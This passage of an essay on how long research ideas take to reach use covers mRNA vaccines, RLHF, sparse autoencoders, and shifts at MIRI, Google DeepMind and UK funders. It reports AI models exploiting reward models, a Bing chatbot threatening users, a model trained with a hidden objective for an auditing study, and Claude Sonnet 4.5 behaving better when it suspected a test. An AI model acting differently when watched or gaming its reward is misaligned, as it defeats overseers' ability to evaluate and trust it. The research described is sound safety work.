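Pieter Cullis's laboratory at the University of British Columbia developed fats whose charge depends on acidity. They are positively charged in the acidic solution where manufacturers assemble the lipid nanoparticles, so they capture the RNA, and they lose most of their charge in the body, which makes them less toxic. Companies then screened large numbers of these fats to find better ones. This research was separate from Karikó's, so funding her work would not necessarily have sped it up.

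The vaccines also needed a good target. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. Antibodies work best if they recognize the protein's original shape, but that shape is unstable. Researchers learned to stabilize it by substituting prolines, which are relatively rigid protein building blocks, at certain points. Before COVID-19 appeared, Barney Graham's team at the National Institutes of Health was already working with Moderna on an mRNA vaccine that used this method against MERS, a related coronavirus.

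Some of the remaining work was less dramatic, such as removing contaminants from the mRNA, finding safe doses and learning to run human trials. In 2017, CureVac published the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease, rabies.

### Eleven months in 2020

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus around January 10, 2020. American regulators authorized the vaccine from BioNTech and its partner Pfizer on December 11, and Moderna's a week later.

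Moderna completed the first stage in about nine weeks, giving the vaccine to its first volunteer on March 16. It was this fast mostly because the company already had its modified mRNA and nanoparticles, and its government partners already knew how to stabilize the spike. The main new ingredient was the sequence, and making an mRNA vaccine produce a different protein requires little more than changing the mRNA's sequence.

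Testing and authorization took the other nine months, and money and urgency mattered more at this stage. Companies ran trials in parallel that they would normally have run one after another. The United States government spent $2.2 billion on clinical trials and $29.2 billion on buying vaccines, compared with $108 million on manufacturing and further research. *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine* (Morten, 2023) describes how research funding, support for trials and a promise to buy doses reduced Moderna's financial risk. Widespread infection also made the trials faster, because a trial can't show that a vaccine prevents a disease until enough volunteers have caught it.

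Developing an mRNA vaccine quickly apparently took more than money. In *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, Okuyama (2022) compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to do so, and concluded that the two successful companies benefited from years of research and clinical experience with other diseases. Because the comparison included only one unsuccessful company, it can't separate the effect of experience from that of other differences between the companies.

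CureVac provides some evidence that the 2005 result in particular was important. It had worked on mRNA longer than either of its rivals, but its COVID-19 vaccine used unmodified nucleosides. It also used a lower dose, and volunteers produced fewer antibodies. The Nobel committee members think modified nucleosides were critical because they made higher doses tolerable. They note that CureVac's main trial also involved newer variants that were harder to neutralize, which weakens the comparison.

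The world would have had a COVID-19 vaccine within a year even without mRNA. Britain authorized a vaccine based on an engineered virus on December 30, four weeks after it authorized BioNTech's mRNA vaccine. The mRNA vaccines were more effective, with about 95% protection against symptomatic disease in their main trials.

The coronavirus was also a fairly easy target. Weissman had originally wanted to make a vaccine against HIV, which is much better at evading the immune system. The same technology did not produce an HIV vaccine in the twenty years before the pandemic, or in the eleven months it took to develop one for the coronavirus.

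A neglected idea can become useful very quickly if most of the other parts it needs already exist. In January 2020, mRNA vaccines mostly lacked things that money could buy, such as large trials and millions of doses. In 2006, the research on modified nucleosides had been published, but nobody had yet shown that they increased protein production, and no company had tested an mRNA vaccine against an infection in people. If the pandemic had begun then, a government could have offered the same $30 billion and still waited years.

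By 2020 companies had been working with modified mRNA for a decade, so the slow recognition after 2005 probably did little harm to the response to COVID-19. The same delay would have done much more harm if the pandemic had come in 2012.

### Neglected ideas that never worked

Karikó's story, like that of Hinton's group, is well known because the idea worked. Researchers whose neglected ideas failed rarely win prizes or publish memoirs, even if reviewers also called their work risky and slow. We therefore can't use her case to estimate how often such refusals are mistakes.

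Funders in the early 1990s had a difficult choice. DNA vaccines looked more promising than mRNA, and they also worked in small animals. But those early results were not repeated in people, probably in part because DNA has to enter the cell's nucleus, while mRNA only has to enter the cell. A funder who backed a persistent DNA researcher in 1992 would have been following much the same advice that people now draw from Karikó's career.

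There is also a bias in the other direction, because good ideas can disappear when researchers give up. Karikó stayed at Penn after her demotion, but many of the applicants who narrowly missed funding in the Netherlands gave up. A fair estimate would have to start from all the proposals a panel refused in a given year and follow both the ideas and the people, including those who quit.

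## How long two alignment ideas took to reach use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, went from a paper about simulated robots and video games to a commercial product in about five years. Sparse dictionary learning, which researchers now use to study what a language model represents internally, took about 27 years to move from a paper on vision to research on language models. We can't infer from either delay how long an alignment idea usually takes to reach use.

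### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. This works well for a game that keeps score. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but people can often recognize one when they see it. RLHF uses their judgments in place of the formula:

1. People look at two outputs from the system and choose the better one.
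2. Researchers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices.
3. They train the original system with reinforcement learning to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point for A gives about 73%. Chess ratings work in a similar way. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

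The reward model makes the method affordable. A system may need thousands of hours of practice, and having people rate all of it would be too expensive. Once the reward model has been trained on a few thousand comparisons, it can rate the rest.

But the system may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In an early experiment with the video game Pong, researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training. The resulting program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons as the system improves helps with this. Later versions for language models also subtract a penalty from the reward:

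R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the original model assign to that response. The penalty grows as the current model gives more responses that the original would rarely have given, where the reward model's scores are less reliable. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

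In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. Making the comparisons took a person less than an hour. On standard simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as giving the program the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed.

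Christiano and colleagues worked at OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, which had been tested on much simpler tasks. Their contribution was to make the method work with modern neural networks at a reasonable price. For an Atari game, they estimated that the human labor would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25.

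Paul Christiano wanted to apply the method to language models. He tried a prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a proper version in the first half of 2018, and later said this schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. A team at OpenAI published the first results in 2019. The models' summaries mostly copied sentences from the original text, and the people who compared the summaries judged them by different standards than the researchers did.

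The 2020 version worked much better. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and took more care in instructing the people who made the comparisons. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries, but adjusting for length lowered the RLHF models' scores by only about five percentage points.

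In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any request. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, on examples of good responses written by contractors, and then applied RLHF. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

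ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

The exact date of RLHF's first commercial use is unclear. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models had become the default for paying customers, and that this was the first time OpenAI's alignment research had reached a product. But according to a footnote, the models customers received used a slightly different training method from the one described in the announcement. Customers had also had access since January 2021 to an earlier version that OpenAI had trained only on written examples.

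A commenter on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* points out that one of OpenAI's main 2022 models learned by imitating responses that people had rated highly. Its successor, which used the full method of a reward model and reinforcement learning, came out a few days before ChatGPT. The delay from the 2017 paper was therefore about four and a half years if measured to the January 2022 announcement, and about five and a half if measured to the successor's release.

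Little of this time was a recognition delay. Researchers at two leading laboratories wrote the 2017 paper, and one of the laboratories kept working on the method. A funder who reviewed the project in mid-2020, just before the summarization paper appeared, would have found robots doing backflips and a language model that mostly copied. These results might not have looked like an outlier, but the researchers could have explained why they wanted to continue.

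The main thing missing was a better language model. *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, quotes Geoffrey Irving, who led the early language work there. Irving recalled that his team struggled to get language models to obey instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. The team worked at a company that was building the models it needed, whereas neural network researchers in the 1990s had to wait for other industries to make computers cheaper.

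### Whether RLHF is a success for alignment

RLHF did come into use. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* called it the company's main technique for aligning its deployed language models, and the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes it as a cornerstone of training after a model's initial training on text. But alignment researchers disagree about whether it has made AI safer or mainly made it easier to sell.

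One argument for calling learning a reward from human judgments a success is that it improved how models behaved. When asked to work only from a given text, InstructGPT, which was trained with this method, made up information in 21% of its responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic responses when told to be respectful, though it was no less biased. Christiano argues that researchers need to solve the basic problem before they can make progress on harder ones. Several more ambitious proposals also rely on this method, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer.

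*What just happened?* argues that this work differs little from what a farsighted researcher would have done to make AI more capable. OpenAI itself said that RLHF mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. A model that follows instructions is more useful both to someone who wants a safe assistant and to someone who wants to make money. The essay calls ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI because it brought many billions of dollars into the field.

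Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He credits its success mostly to a better underlying model and a free, convenient chat interface. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where part of this debate took place, thinks RLHF was essential because written examples give a developer less control over what a chatbot will refuse to say.

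*What just happened?* supports Habryka by citing the InstructGPT result, in which a small model beat one more than 100 times larger. It says the larger model had already learned from written examples, but Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-3, which had not. The comparison therefore does not show that reinforcement learning was better than examples alone. The summarization result is better evidence, because the larger model there had learned from examples and still lost.

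Habryka also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. The chatbot became notorious in early 2023 for insulting and threatening its users. However, the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought the training data had simply been poor.

Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Both figures are rough guesses, and neither estimates the effect of RLHF alone. Even if ChatGPT required RLHF, OpenAI or a competitor would probably have developed it eventually. Both men seem to accept this, to different degrees.

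RLHF is also limited because it trains a system to produce outputs that people judge to be good, and people can't always tell whether an output is good. A person can compare two summaries of a Reddit post, but will have more trouble comparing two designs for a computer chip. Christiano agrees that the simple method may fail for more capable systems, and said he worked on it partly to prepare for improvements.

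RLHF's commercial value makes it a poor guide for funders to how long other alignment ideas will take to reach use. OpenAI paid for the research, supplied the models and had a product that could use the result. It noted that developers are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes their models worse at other tasks. An idea that makes AI safer without making it more useful may take longer to reach use than RLHF did, or developers may never adopt it.

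### Sparse dictionary learning

Bruno Olshausen and David Field published their method in 1996 to explain why many cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to short edges at a particular position and angle. They suspected that this is an efficient way to represent natural scenes, because a few such edges are enough to describe a small part of a typical image.

They wrote a program that learned a "dictionary" of patterns from photographs of nature. The program had to rebuild each small patch of an image by adding up patterns from the dictionary, using as few as possible. If x is the patch, dᵢ are the patterns and aᵢ is the amount of each one, a common version of the method minimizes

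|x − Σ aᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ |aᵢ|.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt patch. The second is a penalty for using many patterns, and the constant λ sets its strength. The program had no built-in information about edges, but the patterns it learned looked like the ones that cells in the brain respond to.

The paper soon became well known in neuroscience, whereas Mendel's work was largely ignored for decades. Engineers used related methods in the 2000s to remove noise from images, and by the mid-2010s researchers had applied them to word embeddings.

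Interpretability researchers needed something similar because the individual units of a language model are hard to understand. A single unit may respond to Korean text, legal citations and computer code. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied one explanation, which is that a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern spread over many units. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once, so a method that assumes only a few patterns are active at a time is a natural choice for finding them.

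A sparse autoencoder is a fast way to do this for a large network. The original method had to search for the best amounts aᵢ for every image separately. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a small neural network to estimate them in one step:

aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Here x is the list of activity levels in one layer of the language model, and the weights wᵢ and bᵢ are learned together with the dictionary. Researchers then collect the text passages that most activate each pattern, or "feature", and try to work out what it represents. They can also increase or suppress a feature to see how the model's behavior changes.

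In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen and LeCun, applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. The approach became popular in alignment research only in 2023, when Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and then a team at Anthropic, published results with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's team took a layer of 512 units in a very small language model and found more than 4,000 features, many of which were much easier to interpret than the units. One feature responded to DNA sequences and another to legal language.

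### What sparse autoencoders have achieved

The method also worked on large models. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when the researchers raised it far above its normal level, the model claimed to be the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. A feature for deception doesn't show that the model deceives anyone, since it would need one to understand a novel in which characters lie.

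The features also leave out part of what the model is doing. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then replaced the model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the compute. If a dangerous plan were in the missing part, someone looking only at the features would not see it.

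Several tests in 2025 compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, and most of the results were disappointing:

- Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used features to detect properties of text in 113 datasets, including some with little or unreliable data. The features gave no consistent advantage over standard classifiers trained directly on the model's activity.
- A benchmark called AxBench tested ways of steering a model toward a chosen concept. Simply asking the model in the prompt worked better than changing its features.
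- Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data with different random starting weights. In one large language model, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs, so the features can't simply be a list of the concepts the model uses.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method a lower priority that year after similar results of its own.

These tests mostly used tasks where the researchers already knew what they were looking for. A sparse autoencoder might be more useful when they don't. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke odd behavior. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. This shows that access to the model and its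 training data helps, but the successful teams used so many methods that we can't tell how much the sparse autoencoders contributed.

Anthropic also used the method in an audit before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Researchers looked for features that had become more active during training and found several related to fake or suspicious situations. When they suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, it misbehaved more often in some tests, so some of its good behavior seems to have depended on suspecting a test. The model had often stated this suspicion in its responses, so the autoencoder did not reveal the problem by itself, but it helped the researchers check whether the suspicion affected behavior.

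Sparse autoencoders have reached use in the sense that a developer has relied on them for part of a real audit. There does not seem to be a public case in which they revealed a serious danger that simpler methods had missed.

### Comparing the delays

The figures of five and 27 years do not measure the same thing. The first ends with a product, and the second ends with research on small language models. Other starting and end points are just as reasonable:

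| Idea | From | To | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2022 | 10 years |
| RLHF | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years |
| Sparse dictionary learning | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Alignment research on language models, 2023 | 27 years |
| Sparse dictionary learning | Olshausen and Field, 1996 | Audit before a release, 2025 | 29 years |
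| Sparse dictionary learning | Alignment research on language models, 2023 | Audit before a release, 2025 | 2 years |

The delay for RLHF would be 70 years if we counted from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model behind its formula for predicting people's choices. Nobody would count from then, because Bradley and Terry weren't trying to train AI systems. Olshausen and Field weren't either, so the same objection applies to counting a delay from their work.

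Most of the 27-year delay was also unavoidable. The transformer dates from 2017, so alignment researchers had no transformers to study for the first 21 years. By 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, they could have tried the method on a fairly capable language model without much computing power. The avoidable delay was therefore probably about four years at most. It was an unusual recognition delay, because the idea was famous in one field and people in another took a while to see that it solved their problem.

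A funder could have shortened that four-year delay by paying a few neuroscientists to spend time with interpretability researchers in 2019. Funding more sparse coding research in 1996 would have been a very indirect way to get the same result.

### Why a young field can't show long delays

More cases would not yet be enough to work out a typical delay for alignment research. Organized work in the field is little more than a decade old, and although a few people worked on the problem earlier, most of the research is much more recent. An idea from 2014 that needs 20 years will not reach use until 2034, so it can't appear on a list of successes today.

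Suppose the field produced ten important ideas a year from 2014 through 2025. Half of them take five years to reach use, and half take 20. By the end of 2026, the 40 fast ideas from 2014 to 2021 are in use, but none of the slow ones are. Someone who studied only the ideas in use would find that each took five years, although the average for all the ideas is 12.5.

Starting from a list of all the ideas, including those that have not succeeded so far, would help. In the example, the list would contain 80 ideas from 2014 to 2021, half of them still unused. It would show that the successes are not typical, but not whether the unused ideas need 20 years, need 50, or will never work. Statistical methods for incomplete waiting times can estimate what share of ideas reach use within about 12 years, but they need further assumptions to estimate delays longer than the observation period.

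Sparse dictionary learning avoids this limit only because it began in an older field. Searching for similar ideas would find other long delays, but that sample would also be biased, because we would start with methods that alignment researchers now use and trace them back, without counting the many methods from 1996 that they never needed.

No systematic data seem to exist on how long safety research takes to reach deployed AI systems. The closest is a dataset in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which contains 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, selected from 9,439 papers on generative AI. It could provide a starting list, but the study analyzed the papers' topics and did not record whether or when a developer used their results.

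Adding those dates would be difficult. The same study reports that AI companies increasingly keep research findings internal, so outsiders may not learn that a company has adopted an idea. Even for InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in unusual detail, the method in the paper was not quite the one used to train the models its customers received. A researcher could privately ask developers when they first used each method and which published ideas they tried and dropped.

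## Two alignment programs that changed course

Organizations sometimes stop slow research before anyone knows whether it would have worked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, mainly because its leaders thought too little time remained before very powerful AI arrived. In late 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and turned to problems where it could test its progress on current models.

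### Agent foundations and logical induction

MIRI was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. It turned to alignment around 2003, after its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky decided he had been wrong to think that greater intelligence would bring better morals. From 2013 it focused mainly on agent foundations. Its researchers wanted a theory of rational choice for a reasoner that is part of the world, has limited computing power, and might be able to rewrite its own program. Existing theories mostly describe a reasoner that stands outside the world and has unlimited computing power.

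Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is one of the program's best-known results. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory requires every provable statement to have a probability of 1 from the start, which no real reasoner can manage. For example, the definition of pi determines all of its digits, but someone who hasn't calculated a particular digit is still uncertain about it. An AI system would face the same problem if it had to predict what another program will do without running it.

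Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 means a probability of 30%. Every day a theorem prover proves some more statements, and traders buy and sell shares. If a trader buys nₜ(φ) shares in statement φ on day t at price Pₜ(φ), its total gain is

G = Σ nₜ(φ) × [V(φ) − Pₜ(φ)], summed over all statements and days,

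where V(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and sales count as negative purchases. While a statement is undecided, both values are considered possible if they fit the theorems proved so far. The prices are good if no trader whose strategy a reasonably fast program could carry out can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss.

For example, suppose the market keeps offering shares at $0.20 in statements that some very distant digit of pi is a 7. About a tenth of such digits should be 7s. A trader who sells one share in each statement collects $0.20 and pays out $0.10 on average, so it gains about $100 over 1,000 statements and can keep going. Good prices can't be exploited this way, so in the long run they must settle near $0.10, unless a fast program can find a pattern in the digits.

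Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. It simulates the traders and sets each day's prices so that the traders together can gain almost nothing. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and the proof doesn't show how long the prices take to become good. A reviewer in 2019 would have found an elegant answer to an old question but nothing an AI developer could use.

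### MIRI's reasons for stopping

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to new engineering-heavy projects, which it mostly kept secret, and continued agent foundations on a smaller scale. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the newer projects, which he had been most excited about, had "largely failed". MIRI still thought well of agent foundations, and its two favorite pieces of public work from that year were both in that area. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. The other was infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider.

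But Soares's reason for giving up on the newer projects could apply to any slow research. He wrote that alignment researchers were working under a deadline, and that if a project was slow enough, they would do better to drop it and try something else. He could not tell whether the projects had failed because of how MIRI carried them out, because the subject was hard, or because the theory was wrong.

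In 2021 and 2022, MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size rather than trying to expand it. In its January strategy statement, MIRI (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its new goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It would still fund some alignment research, but had become more pessimistic about whether the work "will have time to bear fruit" unless policy provided more time. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, would arrive. The median forecast was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person forecasting 52.

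The team left in June. In its newsletter, MIRI (2024) explained that AI capabilities had advanced rapidly, and that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about agent foundations "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, and had also considered fiscal sponsorship, in which it would have handled administration for an independent group with its own restricted funding.

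Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason. In a year-end update, MIRI (2024) projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019.

It is harder to separate lack of time from lack of progress, because a project is too slow only if the remaining work, at the current rate, would take longer than the time left. In its newsletter, MIRI emphasizes that the time remaining had shrunk, but in its January statement it also describes progress to date, including its own, as small compared with what was needed. Agent foundations had become its focus 11 years earlier, and the median forecast left another nine. If MIRI had been happy with its progress in those 11 years, it might have thought nine more worth using.

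MIRI was now campaigning for a pause in AI development, and a commenter on its newsletter asked why it didn't sponsor research that would need the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the organization still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders lacked "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular". Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to believe that people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting technical alignment.

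MIRI's official reason was that it expected to run out of time, and rapid AI progress probably explains why it acted when it did. But MIRI might not have kept the team even with more time, because its leaders also doubted that this team's research would solve the problem.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart argued in a note to the January statement that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help in designing safety standards. A commenter outside MIRI thought that researchers might solve alignment within ten years, because only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and many of them made the same assumptions. The commenter also wrote that conceptual progress often looks like one person doing something strange until it suddenly makes sense to everyone else, citing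 Newton, Darwin and Einstein. We remember these people, like Hinton and Karikó, because they succeeded. The small number of attempts is a better argument, since a few failures are weak evidence that a hard problem has no solution.

### Where the agent foundations team went

The research continued after the team left. In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and planned to continue much as before. His main project, "tiling agents", is about when an AI system that can modify itself will preserve properties that matter for safety. A system can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, so it needs general reasons to believe that the successor will keep those properties. People might be able to use the same theory to determine when they can trust an AI system.

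Demski had not found a grant and asked readers for regular donations through Patreon. He thought secrecy at MIRI had slowed his research considerably by depriving him of feedback, and he planned to work more openly.

Another route was the learning-theoretic approach to alignment, the research agenda that includes infra-Bayesianism. ALTER (2024), an Israeli research organization, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel and another researcher to work on this agenda as MIRI moved away from mathematical research. Someone who was helping the MIRI team find a new institutional home expected most members to get fiscal sponsorship as individuals, perhaps under a shared organization. He had first opposed the split, partly because he wanted the theory to be ready if AI systems became able to help with it. After talking to the team, he decided its members would be better off outside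 an organization that had lost hope in their work. But they had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, and the group's fate after 2024 is much less well documented than its departure.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

The Google DeepMind researchers stayed together and changed what they worked on. They had been doing mechanistic interpretability, whose most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a network's learned weights into an algorithm people can follow.

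Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from this goal over the previous year. The team now picks problems that it thinks need solving for AGI to go well and that suit its skills. It measures progress with "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for the real problem. For instance, researchers can train a model to hide something and then see whether an interpretability method finds it.

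Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in a talk in December. As Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described it, Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was in a test had gone better with simple activation steering than with more complex methods. In a common version of steering, researchers record a layer's activity on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

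v = mean(x | looks like a test) − mean(x | looks ordinary).

They then subtract a multiple of v from the layer's activity while the model runs, which makes the model behave more as if it were not being tested. This requires two sets of prompts but no understanding of the rest of the network.

The team had also seen sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler methods on practical tasks, even though many of the features the autoencoders found were easy to interpret. Without these tests, researchers might have spent years improving the features without noticing that they were not much use for such tasks. I think this is the best reason for the change, and it would apply even if AI timelines were long.

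In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda said the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead and that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, so a shortage of people was a less plausible explanation for slow progress there than in agent foundations.

### Replies from defenders of full understanding

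Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, disagreed. He argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field had made plenty of progress toward explanations that are simpler and more faithful to what a network does. One of his examples was his own team's work on sparse circuits. The team trained small language models in which most weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. It could then isolate the few units and connections a model needs for a simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in code. These models are much less efficient to train than ordinary ones, and it remains unclear whether anyone can explain a large commercial model this way.

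Gao also argued that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out why a model behaves as it does. This matters most when different explanations predict the same behavior. A model may behave well in a test because of its training or because it has noticed that it is being tested, and its behavior may not reveal which. Steering can help, but only if researchers have already thought of the second explanation and collected prompts for it.

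Yogesh, a less well-known critic, argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the pragmatic approach was an unstable compromise. Yogesh warned that a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor, and concluded that researchers should commit either to understanding the network or to improving a measured result. That seems too strict, since a tool that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if researchers know how often it is wrong. But proxy tasks can measure its error rate only on problems that researchers know how to build into a test.

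Proxy tasks can also undervalue a result when they don't test its main use. Linnainmaa's method for estimating rounding errors, for instance, would have done well on a test about rounding errors, but the score would not have shown that the method could train neural networks.

The two sides may disagree less than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind argued that more researchers should take the pragmatic approach "on the margin", which leaves room for some to pursue full understanding. If Gao's group and others continue, the field could still reach that goal while DeepMind works on problems with faster feedback. The risk is that too many groups make the same choice as DeepMind.

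### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, responded to fast AI progress by funding more theory. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total later rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. CIFAR, which had supported Hinton's group, was among the funders. The first round had more than 800 applicants. AISI asked 101 for full proposals and funded 60 projects, about one for every 13 applicants.

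The projects draw on mathematics, economics, learning theory and cognitive science, among other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are studying how developers might shape an AI system's behavior by choosing what it remembers and forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

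UK AISI funds such work mainly because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. A supporter quoted on its website argued more specifically for mathematical guarantees. If a capable system is searching for ways around a safeguard, the safeguard has to withstand that search. Tests cover only the situations that testers tried, while a proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, although those assumptions can be wrong.

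Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's early work on RLHF for language models, is now AISI's chief scientist. In a UK government press release, he called alignment urgent and under-resourced, and said progress was too slow. MIRI had largely agreed about the pace, but concluded that it should stop its alignment research. Irving hopes that more money and people will raise the amount of work completed each year, which is r in the earlier formula. MIRI's leaders apparently doubted that any realistic increase would be enough.

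The project's funding terms leave limited room for slow research. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and average about £450,000. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, the average grant pays three people for a year and a half. There is no standard grant length. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, AISI sets support case by case, taking the project's duration into account, and normally pays monthly in arrears after reports on milestones. Proposals must be feasible within their timeline and have "clear, tangible outputs". A mathematician could meet these conditions by promising a theorem, but would have trouble if the first two years were likely to be spent finding the right question.

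It is also unclear how long the funding will last. AISI had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but later announced it was unlikely to run a similar program that year. It gave no reason but said it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, another British program, changed course because AI was improving faster than expected. It is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. The program originally planned to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would use mathematical models and proofs to check that other AI systems were safe to use in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. One part of the program, Technical Area 1, would develop the mathematical tools, and another, Technical Area 2, would train AI systems to use them.

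ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals for Technical Area 2. The winner was to lead a second phase, with a budget of £18 million according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). But in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the program's director, David Dalrymple, wrote that ARIA had stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund would soon appear in ordinary models anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every team.

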